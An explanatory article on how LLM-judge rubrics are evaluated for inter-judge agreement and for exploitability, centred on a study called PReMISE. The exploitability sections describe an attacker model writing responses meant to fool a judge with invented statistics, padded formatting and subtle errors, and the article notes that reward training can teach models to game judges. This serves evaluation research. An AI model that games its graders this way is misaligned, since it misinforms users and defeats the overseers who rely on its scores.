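# Judge agreement and exploitability when LLM-judge rubrics are refined against adversarial responses

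## Rubrics, LLM judges and responses written to fool them

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that follows written instructions to score a response to a prompt or pick the better of two responses. The responses usually come from other language models. Developers use LLM judges for tasks that have no answer key. A program can compare a mathematical result with the known one or test whether code runs correctly, but it can't determine whether a reply to a worried patient is safe. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, compares grading by code, human experts and LLMs. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can reject valid answers that take unexpected forms. Human experts are the reference standard, but they are slow and expensive. LLMs can grade free text at scale, but their verdicts vary between runs and must be calibrated against human graders.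 *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in several cases an LLM grader matched or beat non-expert human graders for less than a thousandth of the time and money.

Early LLM judges received little guidance on how to score. Under one prompt from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the model acts as an impartial judge, compares an answer with a reference answer, corrects any mistakes and ends with a rating from 1 to 10. The model has to decide for itself what separates a 6 from an 8. A rubric puts that distinction in writing. The term comes from educational measurement, and Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define it for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing their outputs. They say the criteria should be independent of one another, and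 separate evaluators should be able to check each one and get the same result. Statistics of agreement between judges test how close a rubric comes to that last ideal. A criterion is one written standard that a judge applies to a response, and a rubric is the whole set of criteria that the judge receives.

Explicit criteria seem to help LLM judges, within limits. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reviews studies of short-answer scoring, reading comprehension and essay marking in which LLM scores tracked human scores when the task was structured and the criteria were explicit. The evidence is thinner outside such settings. It is also unclear how finely to divide the criteria. Anthropic advises using an isolated judge for each dimension of a task, but Dev and colleagues found that splitting up the criteria did consistently worse than simpler approaches,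 such as a single rubric, across four expert-graded benchmarks.

### One judge, different instruments

The score a judge gives a response can be written J(p, x; c), where p is the prompt, x is the response, c is the criterion and J is the judge, meaning a particular model with fixed instructions and settings. A rubric with K criteria yields K scores for each response. The notation is adapted from *PReMISE* (2026), a study from Amazon's AGI group by Roy, Pujari and colleagues on how to audit and rewrite criteria. Their central point is that, for anyone who relies on the scores, the same model with a different criterion is a different measuring instrument. Replacing c with c′ while keeping J gives a different function of the response, J(p, x; c′), which can put the same two responses in the opposite order.

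Some experiments vary c deliberately. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), five judge models chose between pairs of answers under a standard rubric, a strict one that treats any material error as grounds for rejection, and a third that has the judge check factual support before choosing. *When Rubrics Backfire* documents rubric edits that look natural and pass the standard validation checks, yet cut the judge's accuracy in the domain of interest by up to 27.9%. That figure is the worst case and doesn't indicate the typical loss, but hardening a criterion involves the same kind of careful rewording. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also hints that wording affects verdicts, since a predictive model that saw only the text of a criterion, and never the response, guessed the judge's verdict better than chance. Part of this is presumably because a demanding criterion fails most responses whoever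 applies it, and the paper claims only an association.

Roy and colleagues illustrate the danger with a shop whose policy requires customers to return electronics within 30 days. A model answers a customer's question fluently but invents a 60-day return window. The judge, using a criterion like "helpful, factual, and clear", gives the answer a high score. On a strict reading, the answer fails the criterion because it isn't factual. But the criterion doesn't explicitly require the judge to compare the number in the answer with the number in the policy, and a confident, well-organised paragraph looks factual. Roy and colleagues consider the judge's inability to tell the false answer from a good one under this criterion a larger fault than the false answer itself.

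The obvious fix is to change c. Anthropic's guide has a similar example, a support agent handling a refund, and one of its sample criteria is that the response be based on what the agent found when it looked up the policy. With a criterion like that, the same judge can check the response against the policy. The judge also needs the policy text in its input, because no wording will let it catch a wrong number if it doesn't have the right one.

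An exploit response is one that scores high on a criterion while violating the criterion's purpose. The 60-day answer is an example, whether it was accidental or deliberate.

### Two formats and two kinds of rubric

An LLM judge can rate a single response on a scale (absolute scoring) or choose the better of two, sometimes with the option of a tie (pairwise comparison). The choice of format affects how easily style influences the judge. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, and had a model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, run longer or flatter the reader. The rewrite reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of cases under pairwise comparison and about 9% under absolute scoring. The judges were open models from 2024, the smallest with three billion parameters, so these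 percentages may not apply to current systems. Absolute scoring can, however, miss small differences in quality, and raters may use the scale differently, with one giving a 5 where another gives a 6.

PReMISE uses both formats. To measure agreement, judges compare two responses on a criterion, using a scale from 0 (the first is much worse) through 5 (they are equal) to 10 (the first is much better). To measure exploitability, a judge scores a single response. The two figures cover the same criteria but come from different procedures, which matters when weighing a loss in one against a gain in the other.

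Rubrics also differ in whether their criteria apply to one prompt or many. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, has both kinds. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes each item as a criterion, a number of points (negative for things a response should avoid) and a mark for whether the response met it. The grading prompt, reproduced in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), gives the judge one criterion at a time, and a criterion with several parts counts as met only if all of them hold. When *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries, 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria were each specific to one conversation and 6,152 were shared across conversations. *Rubric Based Judge*, a product of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is more specific still, because it automatically generates new criteria for every prompt.

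A criterion written for a single prompt can contain the answer. For the shop, it could require the figure of 30 days. A reusable criterion does not have to be rewritten for each question, but it must express the same demand in general terms, for instance that statements about a policy match the policy supplied. General terms leave more room for a response that satisfies the wording without meeting the demand. Roy and colleagues study reusable criteria and point out that reuse also spreads flaws, because a loophole in a criterion is open on every prompt to which the criterion applies.

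### What people do with the scores

The lowest-stakes use of judge scores is to report quality. *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of magistrate-level legal writing, uses four LLM judges to score each answer from 0 to 10 against the official rubrics, and reports each judge's scores and the mean. If a few answers exploit the rubric, the average is somewhat too high.

Developers also use scores for selection. A system may generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score, or a developer may discard training data that scores below a threshold. When scores are used this way, a rare exploit does more harm than its frequency suggests. If nine honest answers score 7 and one exploit response scores 9, the mean rises only from 7 to 7.2, but a system that keeps the highest-scoring response will give the user the exploit.

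The third use is as a reward in training. The developer has a model produce responses, scores them under the rubric and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Chen and colleagues describe how this extends reinforcement learning, which works most easily where a program can verify the answer, to tasks where none can. This training can also produce responses that fool the judge without anyone intending it. If inventing a generous return window earns a higher score than quoting the real one, training will make invented windows more likely.

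### The PReMISE study

Swastik Roy, Rajkumar Pujari and six colleagues at Amazon AGI released PReMISE in May 2026. The name refers both to the paper and to the framework in it, which derives a reusable rubric from data, audits any rubric, and edits criteria that do badly in the audit. (Roy and colleagues often call a single criterion a "rubric", which can confuse a reader who goes to the original.)

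The data come from four collections of response pairs, where both responses answer the same prompt and a label marks the preferred one. HH-RLHF comes from work on training a helpful and harmless assistant. HelpSteer3 has human annotations over a range of tasks and languages. Arena-Expert-5K is the expert subset of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from different models. Roy and colleagues treat all their data as human preferences, but the paper that introduced the fourth collection, UltraFeedback, describes its labels as AI feedback. Roy and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs from each collection for deriving rubrics, 500 for most of the audit and a separate 3,000 for testing how well a judge with the rubric predicts the labels.

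To derive a rubric, a model first lists criteria on which the two responses in a pair differ. The framework then repeatedly groups similar criteria and rewrites each group as one criterion. On UltraFeedback, this reduced 3,151 candidate criteria to 711. Of these, 40 had the support of at least ten original candidates, and the final rubric of about 20 criteria came from those 40. Roy and colleagues compare the result with rubrics from five earlier methods.

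| Rubric source | What the rubric comes from | Criteria per rubric (mean of four datasets) | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | Preference labels, compressed into a few principles | 2.8 | Choose the response that gives clear context |
| Auto-Rubric | A small number of preference pairs | 20 | The response converts pounds to ounces correctly |
| AutoRule | A model's written reasoning about preferences | 26.2 | Cite authoritative or peer-reviewed sources |
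| CritiQ | Human preferences, in a method first meant for judging data quality | 5.8 | The ideas connect logically |
| AgentEval | A description of the task, without preference data | 4 | The response is helpful |
| PReMISE | Differences between preferred and rejected responses | 20 | Every claim rests on reported evidence or an established mechanism |

The word "reusable" is used loosely, for both very general and very narrow criteria. AgentEval's four criteria (helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and relevance) fit nearly any prompt. Only about 3% of Auto-Rubric's criteria apply to a typical UltraFeedback prompt, and its HelpSteer3 rubric includes a criterion about a paper on the board game Hex.

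The audit has four axes:

- Structural adequacy: whether each criterion is well formed, for example whether it covers one behaviour and has clear limits.
- Reliability: how far scores stay the same across judges, repeated runs and rewordings of the criterion. Inter-rater agreement, which the study measures with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha (α), is one part of this.
- Preference fit: whether the criteria capture what made people prefer one response to another.
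- Adversarial robustness: how hard it is to get a high score while defeating a criterion's purpose. The measure is the Verified Fool Rate (VFR), the share of deliberate attacks that succeed.

The main measure of preference fit is preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which a judge using the rubric picks the response that humans preferred (or, for UltraFeedback, that AI feedback favoured). Guessing would give 50%. In PReMISE, the judge gives five verdicts on each pair and the majority counts. Judges are commonly tested this way, and *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes benchmarks in which the preference may come from people or from GPT-4.

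A judge can predict preferences fairly well without a rubric. DeepSeek-V3, one of the three judges tested, reached 67.8% accuracy with no rubric when it gave a single overall verdict, 65.2% with the rubric that PReMISE first derived, and 68.6% after Roy and colleagues chose criteria for their fit to the preferences. The first rubric therefore made the judge slightly less accurate than having no rubric, and the improved one raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. Preference accuracy also doesn't measure how exploitable a judge is, because the pairs consist of ordinary responses that nobody wrote to attack a criterion.

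No rubric source led on all four axes, and an edit that helps on one can hurt on another. Rewriting PReMISE's criteria against exploit responses lowered the VFR from 46.4% to 36.0% in the more cautious of two versions, with a small drop in agreement. The other version lowered the VFR further but also reduced agreement more. Both agreement and exploitability matter to the operator, meaning whoever runs the judge. When agreement is low, a response's score depends on which model graded it, and when exploitability is high, a good score may have gone to the 60-day answer. An operator who rewrites criteria to resist exploitation therefore needs to know how the rewrite affects agreement between judges and how much agreement is worth giving up.

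## How agreement between judges is measured

Whether 90% agreement between two judges is good depends on how often they would agree by chance. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) give an example in which 95% of utterances are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two annotators who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 90.5% of the utterances (0.95² + 0.05²), so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Chance agreement also depends on the number of categories, since random choices match half the time with two equally common labels but only a third of the time with three. Researchers who want to compare agreement across tasks therefore use statistics that correct for chance.

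### Krippendorff's alpha

The statistic in PReMISE is Krippendorff's alpha (α). Klaus Krippendorff developed it for content analysis, in which people classify newspaper articles, broadcasts and similar material according to written instructions. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ, the observed disagreement, is the average difference between two scores that different judges gave the same item. Dₑ, the disagreement expected by chance, is the average difference between two scores drawn at random from all scores, across all judges and items. α is 1 if the judges always agree, 0 if Dₒ equals Dₑ, and negative if Dₒ is greater than Dₑ.

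The size of a difference depends on the kind of scale. With unordered categories, the difference is 0 if two scores match and 1 if they don't. With ordered scores, a disagreement between 3 and 7 should count for more than one between 5 and 6. Ordinal weighting therefore counts the scores in the pool that lie between the two values, adds half of the scores at each end, and squares the result. In one of Krippendorff's examples, the pool has nine 1s, thirteen 2s, ten 3s, five 4s and three 5s. The distance from 1 to 3 is 4.5 + 13 + 5 = 22.5, and the distance from 3 to 5 is 5 + 5 + 1.5 = 11.5. Both disagreements are two steps wide, but after squaring, the first weighs almost four times as much as the second because more of the pool's scores fall in that part of the scale.

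The weighting can change α a lot. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) uses ratings of 40 newspaper articles by five people, who judged on a four-point scale how competitive each article made an election challenger seem. With ordinal weighting, α is 0.76. If the four points are treated as unrelated categories, α is 0.48, because most of the disagreements were only one step wide and this version counts them as much as larger ones.

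The customary minimum for α is 0.80, though a lower limit of 0.67 is also common. Hayes and Krippendorff call their 0.76 "modest". To estimate its sampling error, they recompute α on 10,000 random resamples of the judgments and get a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.81. The ratings very probably fall short if a project requires 0.80, but if it requires only 0.70, the risk of wrongly accepting them is about 1%. In their view, the remaining disagreement must be tolerable for the intended use, so beating chance isn't enough.

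Agreement in PReMISE is low by these conventions. Its initial rubric has a mean α of 0.531, and none of the five earlier methods exceeds 0.582. However, the conventions come from research with human coders. A developer who only wants to compare the average quality of two models can also tolerate more disagreement than one who acts on individual scores.

A minimum level of α also doesn't establish how large a change in α must be to matter. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a panel of five LLM judges score responses before and after a model rewrote the most contested parts of a rubric. They decided in advance to count a change in α only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. On news summaries, α rose by 0.069 and met both criteria, but the judges came no closer to human raters. On a set of dialogues, α rose by 0.027, which was too small to count even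 though its interval excluded zero. With the two refined versions of PReMISE's rubric, α fell by 0.012 and 0.043, both less than 0.05. Han and Kim chose their cut-off for their own panel, so it gives a sense of the size of these losses but can't show that they are harmless.

### Equal disagreement, different α

α divides by the disagreement expected by chance, so it depends on both how often judges differ and how spread out the scores are. Suppose two judges rate 100 responses as high or low and disagree on ten of them.

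| | Even scores | Lopsided scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges say high | 45 | 5 |
| Both judges say low | 45 | 85 |
| Judges split | 10 | 10 |
| Share of all scores that are high | 50% | 10% |
| Observed disagreement | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 0.503 | 0.181 |
| α | 0.80 | 0.45 |

For two judges and two categories, Krippendorff reduces the formula to α = 1 − (n − 1)s / (n₀n₁), where n is the total number of scores (here 200), s is the number of split items, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of low and high scores. In the even case, α is 1 − (199 × 10)/(100 × 100) = 0.80. In the lopsided case, with 180 low scores and 20 high ones, α is 1 − (199 × 10)/(180 × 20) = 0.45. If the judges had agreed on low 90 times and never on high, α would be slightly negative despite 90% raw agreement.

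The lower figure reflects a difference that matters to anyone who uses the scores, even though the judges differ on ten responses in both cases. Suppose each judge gives the high score in five of the ten disagreements. In the even case, each judge rates 50 responses high, and the other agrees on 45 of them. In the lopsided case, each judge rates ten responses high, and the other agrees on only five. Someone who keeps the high-scoring responses would be right to trust the judges in the lopsided case less.

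*Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* treats low variation as a shortage of information. When nearly every item gets the same score, the data give little evidence of whether the judges can tell items apart. The paper develops two measures of how much the data can reveal about reliability, for researchers to report alongside α. These measures are comparable to the power of a statistical test.

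This makes it harder to compare α before and after someone rewrites a criterion. If the new wording moves most scores to one end of the scale, or makes most comparisons a tie, α can fall even if the judges disagree no more often than before. A lower α could therefore mean that the judges have started to read the criterion differently or that the scores have bunched together. Raw disagreement and the distribution of scores would help to tell which.

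### The agreement test in PReMISE

Roy and colleagues use three judge models, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their output. For each criterion, every judge compares the two responses in each of 500 ordinary preference pairs, writing out its reasoning before giving a whole-number score on the 0–10 scale (5 means equal). Roy and colleagues compute α with ordinal weighting for each criterion from the resulting 1,500 scores, then average over the criteria in the rubric.

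Since the scores are comparisons, α here measures whether judges agree on which response is better and by how much. Two judges could agree perfectly on this and still give a single response different marks because one is stricter overall. So a high α doesn't guarantee that another judge would have given a single exploit response the same high score.

The comparative format also produces ties, because the natural score is 5 when a criterion has no bearing on a prompt. A criterion that seldom applies will therefore get mostly 5s, and its scores will resemble the lopsided case above. Ordinal weighting makes this worse because it treats the gap between 5 and 6 as larger when many scores are 5.

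α depends heavily on the choice of response pairs. For all six rubric sources, it is lowest on Arena-Expert-5K and highest on HH-RLHF. AgentEval's α rises from 0.259 to 0.811, and that of PReMISE's first rubric from 0.304 to 0.719. Much of this could be due to differences in spread, because HH-RLHF includes many pairs in which only one response is harmful, whereas two answers to an expert's question may differ only slightly. Roy and colleagues don't test this explanation, and expert questions may simply be harder to judge.

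In the overall figures, a dataset also counts for more if the method produced more criteria on it. CritiQ produced ten criteria on Arena-Expert-5K, where their mean α was 0.120, and one on HH-RLHF, where α was 0.752. Its overall α is 0.358, but would be 0.485 if the four datasets counted equally. PReMISE's own versions have the same number of criteria on every dataset, so this weighting doesn't affect comparisons between them.

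### Flip rate and paraphrase stability

A judge can also give different results when it repeats a judgment. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, distinguishes stability (whether one coder gets the same result when repeating the work), replicability (whether different coders working independently get the same result) and accuracy (whether the result matches a trusted standard). Replicability is stronger evidence than stability, and accuracy is stronger than both, but a trusted standard is rarely available. α measures replicability. PReMISE has two further measures of reliability, both using only DeepSeek-V3.

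The flip rate measures how stable a judge's verdicts are across repeated runs. DeepSeek-V3 judges the same 500 pairs five times at temperature 0.7, which allows its output to vary, and a pair counts as flipped if at least one run picks a different winner from the majority. For PReMISE's first rubric, the flip rate is 26.3%. If every flipped pair had just one dissenting run, only about 5% of the individual verdicts would differ from the majority. The flip rate also counts only changes of winner, so it includes a score change from 4 to 6 but not a larger one from 6 to 9.

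Disagreement between runs depends heavily on the judge and its settings. Han and Kim's panel used a different measure of this disagreement, which was close to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0 and reached 0.246 for GPT-6 Luna on the news summaries. A flip rate from one model is therefore weak evidence of how stable a criterion will be with another.

Paraphrase stability measures how much the exact wording of a criterion matters. A model rewrites each criterion five times, instructed to keep the meaning and neither add nor remove requirements. DeepSeek-V3 then scores the 500 pairs under each version. Roy and colleagues report the average Spearman rank correlation (ρ) between versions, which is 1 if two wordings put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. ρ depends only on order, so it would stay at 1 if a new wording lowered every score by one point. If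 a paraphrase changes a requirement, ρ falls for a reason that has nothing to do with the judge.

A criterion can do well on these two measures and badly on α. Suppose a criterion favours the answer that "respects the shop's returns policy". One answer states the 30-day limit, and the other helps the customer but never mentions a limit. On every run, one judge model scores the omission as harmless and gives a 5, while another scores it as a failure and gives a 10. Neither model ever flips, and paraphrases that preserve the ambiguity don't change either model's ranking. But the two models disagree on every pair of this kind, which lowers α.

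The rubric sources in PReMISE show similar mismatches:

| Rubric source | α (higher is better) | Flip rate (lower is better) | Paraphrase ρ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 37.8% | 0.544 |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 13.9% | 0.365 |
| AutoRule | 0.513 | 25.9% | 0.585 |
| CritiQ | 0.358 | 34.6% | 0.592 |
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 28.1% | 0.702 |
| PReMISE, first rubric | 0.531 | 26.3% | 0.597 |

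Auto-Rubric has the lowest flip rate and the lowest α, probably because its criteria are narrow. When the criteria detect no relevant difference between two responses, the judge can return "equal" on every run, while the lack of spread lowers α and ρ. Auto-Rubric's mean α also excludes HelpSteer3, for which there is no value. Inverse CAI has the second-highest α and the most flips. These results are compatible because the α runs use temperature 0 and the flip runs use 0.7, and because a small change in score can change the winner of a close pair. With human coders, α reflects each coder's own inconsistency as well as disagreement between coders. In PReMISE, the temperature setting keeps much of that inconsistency out of α.

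### Averaging several judges

If one judge is too unreliable, an operator can average the scores of several. Adding judges makes the average more reliable, but it doesn't in itself raise α, which measures how well individual judges agree and, as Hayes and Krippendorff point out, doesn't depend on the number of judges.

Treat each judge's score as the sum of the response's quality on the criterion and an error. Let r be the reliability of a single judge, meaning the share of the variance in its scores that comes from quality. When k judges' scores are averaged, the quality part stays the same. If the errors are independent and equally large, they partly cancel, and their variance shrinks to 1/k of what it was. The reliability R of the average is then given by the Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from psychological testing:

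R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, three judges give 0.75, five give 0.83 and nine give 0.90, so each additional judge helps less than the one before. Substituting PReMISE's mean α of 0.531 for r gives about 0.77 for three judges. This is only an approximation. For two judges and numerical scores, α equals an intraclass correlation, which can serve as r, but PReMISE has three judges, ordinal weighting and an average over many criteria.

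Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Models learn from overlapping data and may share a bias toward confident prose or long answers. Averaging doesn't remove an error that every judge makes, and the shared error also raises the measured agreement. Suppose that quality and error contribute equally to the variance in each judge's scores, so that the true r is 0.5, and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.3. The judges' scores will then correlate at 0.65. With that value, the formula gives 0.85 for a panel of three, but quality accounts for only 0.65 of the variance in the panel's average. Adding more such judges could never raise that share above 0.77.

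Han and Kim found that three Claude models agreed with one another more than three small models from different providers did. Shared errors within a model family would produce that result, but the two groups also differed in model size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a common provider. PReMISE's judges come from three developers, which should make their errors less alike but not independent. Adding judges can therefore offset some of the agreement lost when a criterion is rewritten, though probably less than the formula predicts.

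## How exploitability is measured

To find out how easy it is to fool a judge that uses a given criterion, Roy and colleagues attack it. One model writes responses that are meant to score well without deserving to, the judge scores them, and a third model, the verifier, decides which of the high scores are undeserved. The Verified Fool Rate (VFR) of a criterion c is the share of attacks that succeed:

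VFR(c) = (1/N) Σ HᵢVᵢ

N is the number of attacks. Hᵢ is 1 if the judge scores the i-th attack response at least 7 out of 10 (J(pᵢ, xᵢ; c) ≥ 7) and 0 otherwise. Vᵢ is 1 if the verifier labels the response as exploiting the criterion and 0 if it labels it genuine. Suppose 300 of 500 attacks score at least 7, and the verifier labels 232 of those as exploiting. The VFR is then 232/500, or 46.4%, the same as the average for PReMISE's first rubric. The 200 attacks that scored below 7 stay in the denominator, so a weak attacker produces a low VFR.

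A rubric's VFR is the mean over its criteria. For PReMISE's first rubric, it ranges from 39.4% on UltraFeedback to 54.0% on HH-RLHF.

### Attacker, judge and verifier

The attacker is Kimi-K2-Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It receives the text of the criterion, a user's prompt, a good response to that prompt for reference, and one of six strategies. The strategies are familiar kinds of bad writing:

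- impressive formatting around thin or incorrect content
- detailed material that doesn't address the question
- invented statistics, studies or experts
- jargon and convoluted sentences that hide a lack of substance
- correct information mixed with subtle errors
- so much hedging that the answer commits to nothing

The attacker makes 500 attempts per criterion. In each attempt, it writes one response and can't revise it after seeing the score. It knows exactly what the criterion asks for, so it can tailor the response. Roy and colleagues point out, for example, that an attacker could target PReMISE's criterion on evidence for claims with an answer full of citations and technical vocabulary whose claims have no real support.

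The judge, DeepSeek-V3, then scores each response individually on the criterion, where 7 or more means strong adherence. Responses that score at least 7 go to the verifier, Mistral-Large-3, along with the user's prompt and the good reference response. The verifier also has a list of nine warning signs, including fabricated sources, elaborate formatting with little content, and excessive formality in answer to a simple question. It is instructed to label a response as exploiting if it finds any of them.

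The paper is unclear about how much the verifier knows. The main text describes it in one place as blind to the attack strategy and the judge's score, and in another as blind to the score. An appendix describes it as blind to the criterion under attack. However, the printed prompt includes the criterion and the fact that an AI judge gave the response at least 7. It omits the strategy, the exact score and the judge's reasoning.

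It makes sense to show the verifier the criterion, since it could hardly decide whether a response defeats the criterion's purpose without it. Mentioning the high score is harder to justify. Every response the verifier sees scored highly, so mentioning this can't help separate exploits from genuine answers, but it may make the verifier more likely to flag responses as exploits, or more likely to accept the judge's score. Roy and colleagues don't report a comparison with a prompt that leaves it out.

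### Gaming, over-scoring and good answers

Not every high-scoring response from the attacker is an exploit. For example, a criterion for the shop with the 30-day returns limit could require statements about the policy to match the policy supplied.

In one example of gaming, the attacker claims that section 4.2 of a national returns code gives the customer 60 days. The code does not exist, but the judge gives the response an 8 because the reference sounds official. The response gets its score by appearing to satisfy the criterion while violating its purpose.

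A judge can also over-score an honest but mediocre answer. For example, an answer might tell the customer that shops usually accept electronics returns for about a month and that the receipt should have the details. This is vague and deserves perhaps a 5, but the judge gives it a 7. The judge has made a mistake, though nothing in the answer is designed to cause one. The verifier's instructions state explicitly that a mediocre response does not necessarily game the rubric just because the judge over-scores it.

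An attack response sometimes deserves its high score because it is a good answer. For example, an attacker trying to mislead may still produce a response that gives the 30-day limit and cites the right line of the policy, with too many headings as its only fault. When people examined 25 attack responses that had scored at least 7, they judged 6 to be good answers.

Gaming and honest error are hard to tell apart from the text alone. A model that misread the policy and a model that invented a generous number to please the judge could write the same sentence about 60 days. Both would misinform the customer equally, but the verifier is instructed to treat incidental errors as genuine and strategic ones as exploiting. VFR therefore doesn't measure how often a judge scores bad answers too highly in general, which often happens without any attack. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research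 on errors by automated graders, cites a weak judge that, measured against a panel of stronger models, wrongly accepted 10.3% of the time on medical rubrics and 19.8% on science rubrics. It wrongly rejected less often, at 6.8% and 4.4%.

### Checking the verifier against people

Roy and colleagues had three people label 42 responses as exploiting or genuine and took the majority label as correct. The sample had 25 attack responses and 17 ordinary model responses, all of which had scored at least 7. The annotators agreed reasonably well (α = 0.730), above the looser customary minimum of 0.67 but below the stricter one of 0.80.

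| | People say exploiting | People say genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier says exploiting | 16 | 6 |
| Verifier says genuine | 3 | 17 |

The verifier's precision, the share of its "exploiting" labels that people confirmed, is 16/22, or 72.7%. Its recall, the share of real exploits that it caught, is 16/19, or 84.2%. These figures come from very few responses, so the 95% Wilson intervals are wide, from 52% to 87% for precision and from 62% to 94% for recall. According to Roy and colleagues, most of the six false positives were borderline cases in which the response was technically correct but its style was suspicious. That fits the list of warning signs, several of which concern style.

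If these error rates hold for all the attacks, multiplying the VFR by precision removes the false positives, and dividing by recall adds back the exploits that the verifier missed. The combined factor is (16/22)/(16/19) = 19/22, or about 0.86. This correction lowers the VFR from 0.464 to about 0.40 for the first rubric, from 0.360 to about 0.31 for the rubric refined with no loss of reliability allowed on development data (the constrained rubric), and from 0.299 to about 0.26 for the rubric refined purely for a low VFR (the unconstrained rubric).

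The correction may be wrong because VFR counts only attacks, while the human check also included ordinary responses. People found 19 exploits among the 25 attacks and none among the 17 ordinary responses. The paper doesn't report how many of the verifier's six false positives were attacks. If all six were, the verifier flagged 22 attacks, compared with the 19 exploits people found, and the factor of 19/22 is right. If none were, it flagged 16 of the 19 exploits and no other attacks, so the factor is 19/16 and the corrected rates are higher than the measured ones.

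| Rubric | Measured VFR | Corrected, if all six false positives were attacks | Corrected, if none were |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rubric | 0.464 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Constrained | 0.360 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Unconstrained | 0.299 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

So 0.40, 0.31 and 0.26 are the low end of the range, and even the direction of the correction is uncertain.

A second problem is that the table applies the same factor to all three rubrics, but the verifier's precision depends on how many real exploits there are to find. If refinement eliminates real exploits, a larger share of the responses the verifier flags will be false alarms, and the true improvement will be greater than the corrected figures suggest. If a stricter criterion instead pushes the attacker toward subtler exploits, the verifier may miss more of them, in which case the true improvement will be smaller than those figures suggest.

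*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that if a judge is more accurate on one model's answers than on another's, correcting both models' results with the same error rates can make the worse model look better, with an interval that excludes the true value. Fiedler summarises a judge's accuracy as its sensitivity (recall) plus its specificity (the share of negative cases it labels correctly) minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. In one experiment, the same judge scored 0.09 on one model's biology answers and 0.38 on another's. PReMISE's verifier scores 0.58 on this scale, but nobody has measured it separately for the original and refined criteria. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) similarly warns that when judges of harmful content do well on ordinary text, those results can fail to carry over to text distorted by an attack.

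The standard correction for an imperfect judge avoids the assumption of constant precision. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the formula

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where p is the share of responses that the judge labels positive, q₁ is its sensitivity, q₀ is its specificity and θ is the corrected share. For PReMISE's verifier, q₁ is 16/19 and q₀ is 17/23. Here p has to be the share of *high-scoring* attacks that the verifier flagged, and the paper reports only the share of all attacks. The missing number matters. If 300 of 500 attacks scored at least 7, a VFR of 46.4% corrects to 53%. If 400 did, it corrects to 44%.

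The formula also needs more human labels than PReMISE has. In an example with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, Lee and colleagues need about 200 labels for a 95% interval narrower than 0.1. With PReMISE's 42 labels and error rates, the interval for the share of real exploits among high-scoring attacks is more than 0.4 wide when that share is about half. With 500 attacks, chance variation moves a single criterion's VFR by only about four points either way, and by less once it is averaged over a rubric. More human labels would therefore reduce the uncertainty far more than additional attacks, which would do little.

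### What a low VFR can hide

A judge that never gives a score of 7 or higher has a VFR of zero, even though it rejects good answers along with bad ones. A new wording that makes the judge one point stricter with every response can also lower the VFR. Attacks that used to score exactly 7 now score 6 and no longer count, although the judge is no better at telling them from good answers.

Such a change would have little effect on PReMISE's other measures. α, the flip rate, paraphrase stability and preference accuracy all depend on comparisons between two responses, so extra strictness toward both cancels out.

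VFR therefore needs a companion measure, most naturally the share of good responses that still score at least 7 under the same criterion. If a rewrite lowers the VFR from 46% to 36% and the share of good responses that pass falls from 80% to 62%, the judge has become harsher on good responses and exploits in about the same proportion. If that share falls only to 79%, the judge has become better at spotting exploits. Roy and colleagues don't report this share, but it would be easy to obtain because every attack prompt already comes with a good reference response.

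A criterion can also have a low VFR because it rarely applies. Auto-Rubric, whose narrow criteria seldom apply, has the lowest VFR in the study, at 0.297. Roy and colleagues say this is partly because the attacker has difficulty targeting a criterion that is irrelevant to the prompt. Instructing the judge to give 0 whenever a criterion doesn't apply could lower the VFR in the same way, without making the criterion harder to exploit where it does apply.

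This limits what a comparison between rubrics can show. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about the relative safety of AI systems rest on attack success rates that don't measure the same thing. VFR is an attack success rate, so comparing it before and after a rewrite of the same criterion is more reliable than comparing it between Auto-Rubric and PReMISE, provided the rewrite doesn't change how often the criterion applies or how strict the judge is overall.

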